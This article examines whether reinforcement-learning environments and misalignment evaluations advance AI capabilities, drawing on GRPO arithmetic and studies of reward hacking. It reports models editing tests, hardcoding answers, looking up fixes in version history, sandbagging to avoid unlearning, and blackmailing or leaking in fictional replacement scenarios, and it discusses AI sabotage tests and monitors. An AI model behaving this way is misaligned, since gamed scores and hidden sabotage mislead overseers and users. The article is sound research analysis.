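# Do reinforcement-learning environments and evaluations for misalignment advance AI capabilities, and what do their developers do about it?

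## How one environment can both test and train a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have relied on this method to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and have since extended it to office work. An RL environment is a package of the tasks used in this training, somewhere for the model to carry them out, and a means of scoring its attempts.

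Safety researchers build much the same package to find out whether a model is misaligned. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what a model's developers or users intended. To test for it, researchers give the model a task that leaves room for cheating, lying or sabotage, and record what it does. A company may also be able to use a good test for cheating to make a stronger model. People in the field disagree about how often that happens and how much it matters.

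### What an environment contains

An environment has three parts. The task is an instruction, such as "fix this bug". The sandbox is an isolated computer or simulated application where the model can run commands, edit files or click buttons. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the finished attempt.

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical cases. In one, the sandbox holds a snapshot of a software project with some failing tests; the model has to repair the code, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, the sandbox is a working imitation of Airbnb, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. The same parts can be grouped and named differently. Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task,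 while Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, divides its environments into a dataset, a "harness" and a "rubric".

### One round of training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. One round works as follows.

1. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight. Chance plays a part in what a language model writes, so the attempts differ.
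2. The grader scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose two of the eight pass.
3. The trainer works out the group's average, here 0.25, and subtracts it from every score. Each pass now stands at +0.75 and each fail at −0.25. These differences are the attempts' *advantages*.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts with a positive advantage become a little more likely and those with a negative advantage a little less.

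For G attempts with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops that step because dividing gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. The version without the division is enough for what follows.

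If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the model therefore learns nothing from a task with a 5% success rate in about two rounds out of three. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of groups with identical scores at 44% for a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems. This is why professional environment developers pay close attention to difficulty. Several who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one would consider discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%.

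The scores are also the grader's only influence on the model. Training reinforces a passing attempt in the same way whether it passed for a good reason or a bad one.

### The same run without the update

An evaluation consists of steps 1 and 2. The model attempts the tasks, the grader scores the attempts, and the evaluator reports the average without changing the model's weights. Prime Intellect tells its customers that RL environments and agent evaluations are "the same abstraction". One definition file works for both, and they differ in how the scores are used.

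The makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, released it as a benchmark and were surprised to find others using it for reinforcement learning. They describe this in *Motivation*, the introduction to Harbor, a tool they later built to make such uses easier. A company can also collect the successful attempts from an environment and train a model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't require a group of attempts.

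A good test doesn't always make good training material. A benchmark that no model can solve is still informative as a test, but a model can't learn from it in training because every attempt in a group gets the same reward. A test may also have too few problems. EvilGenie, a cheating benchmark described below, has 154, while researchers who trained small models on a comparable task used 4,000. A test can still be converted into training material, but the conversion may take work.

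### Reward hacking, capability and propensity

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designer did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, describes a coding agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup table of the test inputs. It passed the tests the agent could see but was useless as a compiler. NIST, the US standards agency, treats such loopholes as a problem both in training, where they teach the model a bad habit, and in evaluation, where they make the score measure something other than what the evaluator thinks. NIST judges whether a measurement is valid by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

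That last question is about a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when several courses are open to it, rather than its *capability*, meaning what it can do when it tries. For example, a model may be able both to fix a bug and to delete the failing test, and its propensity is how often it chooses to delete the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws the same distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment* and considers propensity much harder to measure.

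How often a model cheats can change while its programming ability stays about the same. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, and varied the wording of the prompt. With loose wording, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of one set of tasks. With strict wording, which told it to stop and report any faulty test, it cheated on 1%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks did not change significantly.

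It is less clear whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to, but that more capable models did not consistently cheat more when compared across developers. AISI attributes this to the large effect of the details of each company's training, which would also explain why newer Claude models cheated less.

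### Designing a test for misbehaviour

Unlike an ordinary coding task, a misalignment environment must give the model a real opportunity to misbehave and some reason to take it. If the prompt asks for misbehaviour, the result shows only that the model follows instructions.

Gerson and Aditya, two researchers who built more than 20 such environments, published five principles in a guide on the Alignment Forum. They wanted to practise working out *why* a model did something bad, so two of the principles exclude easy cases. The behaviour should have no obvious single cause, and it should not be predictable from the model's training. The other three principles apply to almost any alignment test. The user's wishes must be clear, the setting must not nudge the model towards the bad act, and the situation should be plausible.

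Gerson and Aditya's case for clear wishes rests on a test of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. The model takes an arithmetic exam after reading a document with a warning that it will undergo "unlearning" and not be deployed if it scores above 50%. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs. This could reflect self-preservation or a misreading of the prompt, which included a sentence about the testers wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed. In its written reasoning, R1 often interpreted that sentence as a request for a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed it and reworked the document, the rate fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another. They conclude that confusion explained all of the underperformance. That seems slightly too strong, since their edits also moved the threat into a developers' comment or a changelog, where R1 may have given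 it less weight. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to publish the 60% figure as evidence of a survival drive.

According to Gerson and Aditya, a bad nudge gives the model both a way to misbehave and an excuse for doing so. In one design they discarded, the model finds a note from a "previous instance" of itself with instructions to leave a certain file out of its report to avoid retraining. In a better design, the model is drafting a letter to investors when it finds company files showing that the product is used for mass surveillance. The files contain no hint of what to do. Gerson and Aditya admit that current models seldom misbehave consistently without some contrivance, so designers always have to balance realism against getting any result at all.

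AISI's evaluation shows the same trade-off at a larger scale. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, in the role of research assistant inside an AI company. The assistant has to help study or change an AI model, and the testers vary four things: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the AI under study is the assistant itself, and whether a human is in the conversation. A typical conflict is a request to help make models less inclined to preserve themselves. The assistant could quietly do the job badly, though nobody tells it to. A second model plays the user and the computer, with instructions to look for bad behaviour by convincing the assistant that the task is against its interests without provoking a refusal.

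To make the simulation realistic, the team rebuilt the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared the results with logs of their own staff's work. On everyday tasks, the best model distinguished the simulation from the real logs 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models were much better at this on the sabotage scenarios, often because the high stakes revealed that the scenario was a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a newer method that runs the model inside the actual coding software and intercepts its messages.

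Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some possible cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged them all false alarms. They point out that a model that sabotages only when sure of escaping notice would pass. A result like this also leaves nothing to train on, because if no attempt in a training round contains sabotage, the correct sabotage score is the same for every attempt.

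### A coding task with editable tests

One simple case raises most of the questions about dual use. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a model receives a folder with a problem statement, an unfinished solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. The model must write a program that solves the problem, but it can edit every file in the folder, including the tests. It can therefore get a passing score either by solving the problem or by changing the tests.

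An evaluator can measure how often a model cheats by running it on many problems and counting the cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues looked for cheating with hidden extra tests, an alert for edits to the test files, and a language model that read the solutions. The language model worked best. On 145 sound problems, three commercial coding agents tampered with the tests or hardcoded the answers in about 2% of cases or fewer. On nine problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, the rate was between 22% and 44%. Models cheat much more when honest work can't pass the tests. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of unsolvable tasks.

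To train a model not to cheat, the trainer uses the same folder and lowers the score of any attempt that tampers with the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) instead tried a penalty on two small models based on whether a model's internal activity resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts.

To train a model to code better, the trainer locks the test files and rewards the model for passing the tests. Wu and Tang also did this for comparison, giving half a point for code that compiled and three more points for passing every test.

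An example round of eight attempts shows how close these uses are. Suppose one attempt solves the problem, two edit the tests, and five fail without editing them. Each attempt's advantage depends on how the grader scores the two that edited the tests.

| Attempt | Edits count as a pass | Edits score 0 | Edits score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass (1) | +0.625 | +0.875 | +1.125 |
| Edited tests (2) | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.875 |
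| Honest fail (5) | −0.375 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

When the loophole is open, training rewards cheating exactly as much as solving the problem. Whether a model learns to cheat depends on the model and on how rarely it passes the tests honestly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on an arithmetic puzzle with editable tests. Only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the puzzle. Both of Wu and Tang's models learned to cheat on medium and hard problems, but one stayed honest when the problems were easier.

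Scoring the edits at zero has the same effect as locking the files, so the middle column is ordinary programming training that also discourages cheating. The right-hand column is training against cheating, and it reinforces the honest solution even more. On solvable problems, then, a trainer can hardly teach a model to program without also teaching it not to cheat, or the reverse. But no honest attempt can pass an unsolvable problem, so penalizing cheating there doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem.

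Researchers already combine testing and training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an open model on coding environments with loopholes, then measured its cheating on ImpossibleBench tasks kept out of the training.

Quite different kinds of organization build environments and evaluations for misalignment. METR, which has reported models rewriting the tests in its evaluations, is a nonprofit, and AISI is part of a government. EvilGenie and Countdown-Code came largely out of universities. AI companies have in-house teams and also buy from a growing market of start-ups and data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge. These groups overlap a good deal. AISI built its sabotage test on Petri, a tool that Anthropic released, and one of ImpossibleBench's three authors works at Anthropic.

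## What it means to advance capabilities

The claim that a misalignment environment "advances capabilities" can mean at least four things. The environment may give a model an ability it lacked, or bring out one it already had. It may make the model reliable enough for customers to pay for. Or it may speed up research at the AI company that uses it. One environment can do several of these, and showing each one takes different evidence.

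### New ability or elicitation

Researchers tell a new ability from an old one by giving a model many attempts at the same problem. If the model has a chance p of solving it on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training that only makes rare successes more common raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k about the same when k is large. Training that adds an ability raises both. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, training expands capability only if the model becomes able to solve a problem that was outside the set before training.

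In mathematics, RL seems mostly to *elicit* abilities, meaning that it gets a model to show what it can already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the reasoning of RL-trained models already appeared in samples from the same models before RL. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school maths problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the original model solved all 29, although its success rate on a single try was only 23.5%. The researchers also found that longer training can add modest improvements that are closer to new abilities.

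The evidence is less clear for agents that use tools. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 out of 100 within 64 tries and the trained model solved 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model something new, but this result is weak support. Five questions became solvable and one stopped being solvable, and six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will also fail 64 times in a row about 27% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions.

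*KARL* (2026), a study of RL for agents that search for knowledge, reports a larger gain. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original model with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to find the limit of what the original model could do, but a gain of that size would matter to users.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RL creates abilities depends on the model it starts from. In experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step of a task but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of direct teaching on how to combine the steps, RL produced large gains. The same environment could therefore teach one model a new skill, improve an existing skill in another and have no effect on a third.

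Evaluators elicit abilities too. They want to know what a model could do for someone who tried hard, so before the test they give it good tools, better prompts and some light fine-tuning. Guidelines from ARC Evals, now called METR, sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, disappears with a little training or a repair that works on almost any task. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, has no obvious fix. Some failures are tradeoffs: an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but hurrying it would hurt its work on other tasks. ARC Evals described these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested, but they still give a workable rule: if training on a few examples removes a failure across all tasks, the model probably had the ability already,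 and the training elicited it.

Elicitation can still matter commercially. A company can put an evaluator's better prompts and tools straight into its product.

### Reliability and faster research

A model that solves a problem once in 64 tries is of little use to a customer who can't tell which try was right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from success. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it fails. For example, they score the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.81, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

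Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, accuracy rose over two years but reliability improved only slightly. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Safety work that makes an agent less erratic could therefore increase sales considerably without improving what the agent can do at its best.

An environment can also save time for a company's own researchers. A test for cheating may expose a faulty grader before an expensive training run, or a model trained to be honest may need less checking when it works as a research assistant. Even if the current model is no more capable, the company finishes the next one sooner. Ordinary benchmarks would not measure this speedup, so the company would have to compare how long similar projects take with and without the environment.

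### Gross, counterfactual and differential effects

Suppose a company trains its model in a new anti-cheating environment, and the model's success rate on programming tasks rises from 40% to 46%. The *gross* effect is the difference in success rate between the model with and without this training, here 6 percentage points.

The *counterfactual* effect is the difference from what would have happened if nobody had built the environment. The company would probably have spent the computing time on something else. If training on an ordinary coding environment would have brought the model to 45%, the counterfactual effect is 1 percentage point. The effect can also be measured in time. If the company would have built the same environment itself two months later, the work brought the gain forward by two months.

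An argument about ChatGPT illustrates the difference between a release's total effect on AI capabilities and its counterfactual effect. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post about training models on human feedback, one participant guessed that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Another replied that not all of that sum was counterfactual, because the public would have discovered how good language models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

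The *differential* effect is the gain in safety relative to the gain in capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines differential safety progress as technical improvement that benefits safety properties disproportionately. Suppose the environment also cuts the model's cheating rate from 20% to 11%, and that in earlier models each extra point of programming success came with half a point less cheating. The 6-point gain in programming would then account for 3 points of the 9-point drop in cheating, and the other 6 would be differential progress.

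Work can advance safety more than capabilities and still speed up capabilities. Whether it is worth doing depends on how harmful the speed-up is, and safety researchers disagree about that.

### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues worried that companies could pass off ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and they proposed a statistical check. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. Principal component analysis then gave each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted total captured as much as possible of the variation between models. The capability score of model i is

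Sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where zᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The table shows some of the results. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

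| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used to study oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
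| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including tests of what models know about ethics but not tests of what they tend to do. This is encouraging for misalignment environments, which mostly test tendencies, but Ren and colleagues warn against assuming the pattern will always hold. The correlation also depends on the metric. One measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on a language benchmark. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 because its formula includes accuracy.

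### What later studies found

The models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, are long out of date, but scores on capability benchmarks are still correlated in newer data. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Results for tendencies are more mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, found that across 27 models, honesty fell as training compute rose (correlation −0.60), while factual accuracy increased (0.87). However, *DeepSight* (2026) found that larger open models scored higher than smaller ones on the same test, averaging 0.47 against 0.40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between general capability and a tendency to act safely. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models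 on 904 scenarios. Some of the strongest models scored highest, but Mistral's large model scored below its small one.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) shows how much such figures depend on the choice of models. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak documents, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Expanding the set to 40 models weakened the correlation to −0.16. The correlation between two safety benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. A correlation across a couple of dozen models is therefore a weak basis for classifying a benchmark as "safety" or "capabilities".

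### Why correlation doesn't show what training does

Even a perfect correlation between safety and capability scores would not show that training on a safety benchmark makes a model more capable. A company might release one model a year, each time buying more computing power, which improves programming, and hiring more people to work on refusals, which improves refusals. If programming scores go 30, 50, 70 and refusal scores go 40, 60, 80, the correlation is 1, but training on refusals may add nothing to programming.

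A reader made a similar objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the team behind *Safetywashing*. A team member agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic link and depend on which models and benchmarks the analysis includes. The team wanted to know which safety problems will remain as models improve, and a correlation is a reasonable place to start on that question. But the dispute over environments is about the opposite direction, whether safety training makes models more capable.

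The same problem affects benchmarks in general. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and companies pay to improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models, which were excellent at agentic tasks without being exceptional at advanced mathematics.

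A low correlation between misbehavior and capability also does not prove that training against the misbehavior won't advance capabilities. In UK AISI's tests, cheating did not rise consistently with capability, but training a model not to cheat can also teach it programming.

A researcher can answer the question more directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one in the environment and the other on something else, and then testing both on unrelated tasks. Comparing each copy with the starting model gives the gross effect of its training. The difference between the two copies is the environment's counterfactual effect, but only if the second copy was trained on what the company would otherwise have used, which outsiders seldom know.

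### Five cases

**A Wikipedia-navigation environment.** A critic of safety start-ups invented this example of a product marketed as reducing hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The model gets a question, clicks through articles and earns a point for the right answer. This is mainly capability training. It may elicit or add research skill, as *KARL* suggests, and it may make a search product more reliable, though single-try success fell slightly in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, from 36.3% to 33.5%.

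The safety claim is doubtful because the grader gives zero both to an invented answer and to "I couldn't find it", so training doesn't favor the honest reply. A tester could check the claim by removing the answers from the articles and counting how often the model says it found nothing. A matched comparison on other research tasks would measure the capability gain.

The editable-tests task can elicit or add programming ability if its problems are solvable. It can also make a coding product more reliable for customers, who don't want an assistant that deletes their tests. If the problems are unsolvable, the task can improve only reliability.

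A researcher could separate the two by training one copy of a model with the test files locked and another with editable test files and a penalty for tampering, then comparing them on new programming problems and new opportunities to cheat. If both copies program equally well, the anti-cheating training has added no programming skill beyond what ordinary coding practice provides. If a company already has plenty of coding environments, its models would probably program about as well without this one.

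**Honest reports of failed work.** In this kind of environment, a model attempts a task, fails, and writes a report, which the grader compares with a log of what happened. The main effect is to make the model more reliable, without necessarily increasing the number of tasks it can solve. This benefits customers, and also a company that uses models for its own research, because its staff spend less time checking the model's work.

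A model can report a failure only if it detects it, and detecting it may take skill. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish *calibration*, whether stated confidence matches the success rate, from *discrimination*, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. A model that solves 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. To test whether training changed a tendency or a capability, developers could use failures that the log shows the model had seen. If false reports of those failures become less common and the success rate on new tasks stays the same, the training has changed a tendency. If the model also catches errors it used to miss, it has become more capable. Measuring how long people spend checking its work would show the effect on research speed.

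**Training a model to monitor other agents** means teaching it to read records of their actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Of these cases, this one could speed up capabilities research most directly, because a monitor that scores attempts is a grader, and a company can use a better grader to train a better model. Learning to find other agents' mistakes may also help the model find its own.

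The correlation between a monitor's score and general knowledge depends on how researchers score the monitor. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 when they averaged a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used its accuracy on safe records alone. The benchmark's official score was an even worse guide, since a monitor that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models. A better way to test for capability spillover would be to check whether the trained monitor also finds more bugs in ordinary code, and whether another model learns more when the monitor grades its training.

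In one fictional scenario, the model plays an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. The grader rewards the model for accepting the decision. The scenario requires little skill, so it would not obviously add or elicit general ability, and it would speed up research only indirectly. It could make a model easier to sell if customers worry about such behaviour.

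Wang and colleagues found that Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%, so training has plenty of room to change what models do. Comparing a trained copy of a model with an otherwise identical untrained copy on programming, mathematics and research tasks would test whether the training also affects capability. If the trained copy did no better, any remaining advance would have to come through sales, and the evidence for that would be customers who bought the model because of the training.

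## How fixing a reward hack can improve training for capability

When a training environment has a loophole, each update reinforces cheating along with real solutions. Once the developer closes the loophole, more of each update reinforces real solutions. This is the most direct way safety work on reward hacking could make a model more capable. The size of the effect depends on how often the model cheats and how often it can solve the task without cheating.

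### Two solutions, three cheats and three failures

If the model cheats more often on the earlier coding task with editable tests, eight attempts might include two that solve the problem, three that edit the tests, and three that fail. The grader gives 1 to each honest solution and each cheat and 0 to each failure, so the average is 0.625. Honest solutions and cheats therefore each have an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and failures each have −0.625. The positive advantages add up to 1.875, and the cheats account for 1.125 of that, or 60%.

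Suppose the developer now locks the test files, and the same three attempts still try to edit them. Only the two honest solutions pass, so the average reward drops to 0.25. Each honest solution now has an advantage of +0.75, twice as much as before. Each attempted cheat has an advantage of −0.25, the same as an honest failure.

In general, if h of G attempts are honest solutions and c are cheats, the repair raises the advantage of an honest solution from 1 − (h + c)/G to 1 − h/G. The increase is c/G, the share of attempts that cheated, so closing a rarely used loophole changes very little. The doubling in the example also overstates the benefit somewhat, because a trainer can make every update larger by raising the learning rate instead. Without the repair, however, 60% of the encouragement would still go to cheating at any learning rate.

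The repair doesn't teach the model to program if the model can't yet solve the problem. With three cheats, five failures and no honest solutions, each cheat starts with an advantage of +0.625, so training reinforces only cheating. After the repair, all eight attempts score 0 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The repair does help when there are two honest solutions and six cheats. While the loophole is open, every attempt passes and the model learns nothing. After the repair, the advantage of each honest solution rises from 0 to +0.75, so training reinforces solving the problem honestly.

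Rounds in which only wrong answers pass are fairly common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on short Python problems with about three tests each, and checked the passing programs against a much larger set of tests. In 12 to 14% of the rounds with at least one pass, every passing program failed the larger set. The problem was concentrated in certain tasks. On the worst of these, only 15% of the rounds with both passes and failures contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 99% on tasks with no known leak. Better tests would often have left the model with nothing to learn from on the worst tasks, because every program in the round would have failed.

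### How a hack spreads during training

The share of attempts that cheat rarely stays at three in eight. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a severe case while training small models to repair bugs in real software projects. The sandbox contained each project's full version history, including the later change that fixed the bug, so a single command could reveal the answer. In one run, a 9-billion-parameter model looked ahead in the history in about 5% of attempts after 10 training updates and in 99% after 200.

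The AI company Poolside had the same problem. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, jumped by 20% over a weekend during training. The new score, about 64%, would have topped the leaderboard. The sandboxes contained the version history, a loophole the team easily found and closed.

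Finished models do this too. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. Liu and colleagues point out that an evaluator can correct an inflated score by sealing the sandbox, but a company has to retrain a model that has learned to look up answers.

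The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment did not spread in this way. Their share of the rewarded attempts stayed flat or fell over 400 updates and did not grow in an 800-update follow-up. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In its experiments, hacking increased more when the same wrong answer was rewarded on many tasks, and this effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model. Looking up the fix works on every task with an intact history, and editing the tests works wherever the files are open, but a wrong program that passes three weak tests is useful on only one task. If this explanation is right, closing a loophole that works on many tasks prevents much more wasted training than tightening the tests of a single task.

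*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also offers a theory of how much grading error training can tolerate. It measures a grader by J, the share of correct attempts it accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. If J is above zero, errors mostly slow training without changing the final result. If J is zero or below, more computing power won't help. In the round of eight, the grader accepts both correct attempts and three of the six incorrect ones, so J = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By this theory, the open loophole would slow the company's training but barely reduce the model's final ability.

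That may be too optimistic, because J falls as the model learns to cheat. If all six incorrect attempts edit the tests, J is 0 and the model learns nothing from the round. A developer who measured J at the tenth update of the run with the version history would have missed most of the problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders that make systematic errors on the same kinds of answer, and found that such errors could delay training, leave the model stuck at a lower level, or make training collapse.

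### What better grading did for ability

A few researchers have measured how repaired tests affect a model's ability. Their results range from a clear gain to almost none.

The clear capability gain from fixing reward hacks comes from *Arctic-SWE*. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 public bug-fixing tasks, all of which had passed the usual check that the tests fail before the official fix and pass after it. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong fix still passed the tests. In one task, a function for inverting images crashed on black-and-white ones. The test called the function but ignored the result, so a version that returned the image unchanged passed.

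Liu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the tests, then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. They evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of bugs on which the model scored about 47% before training. The copy trained with the new tests reached 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other copy's best score in 350 updates was 55.5%. The copy trained with the old tests had seemed to learn faster. After 250 updates it had apparently mastered 41% of its training tasks, compared with 29% for the copy trained with the new tests, but some of its successes were probably false.

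Repairing a grader can improve a model's programming, by at least 3.6 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Stopping cheating doesn't account for all of this gain, because stronger tests also catch honest mistakes, and the researchers did not identify which shortcuts the model had used. Most of their comparisons used one run of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference.

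Zhang's experiment was statistically more careful and found almost no gain. Zhang chose the main analysis in advance and trained five pairs of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the original tests for one copy in each pair and the larger set for the other. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but after 400 updates the copies trained with the larger set were just 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

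The two results are compatible, because Zhang's training tasks had less to repair. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests that the audit had judged too loose, whereas only 77 of Zhang's 250 tasks had a measurable leak. Zhang also checked all 2,821 of the main model's programs that had been flagged as wrongly rewarded and could confirm that 48% were wrong. Many of the others had been flagged because of faults in the larger set of tests. Zhang's models were also smaller and the problems shorter.

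*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) also reports longer-lasting gains on medium and hard programming problems from training with better tests. That comparison is less controlled, because the researchers filtered the problems separately for each set of tests and changed the sandbox.

When a model or a rubric does the grading, a bad grader can reverse earlier progress, though a developer who stops training early may see little harm. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models to answer medical questions. With a weak grader, the score on an independent health benchmark peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model that graded mathematics well in ordinary tests. After about 450 rounds, the model being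 trained had learned to exploit this grader, accuracy fell, and the training collapsed.

A repair can also preserve performance on the trained task without improving anything else. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment on tasks that had an exact grader, so the researchers could calculate the true score of every attempt. When trained with an overly generous grader, the model lost some true reward in every repeat run. But training with the exact grader produced no significant gain in tests on other material.

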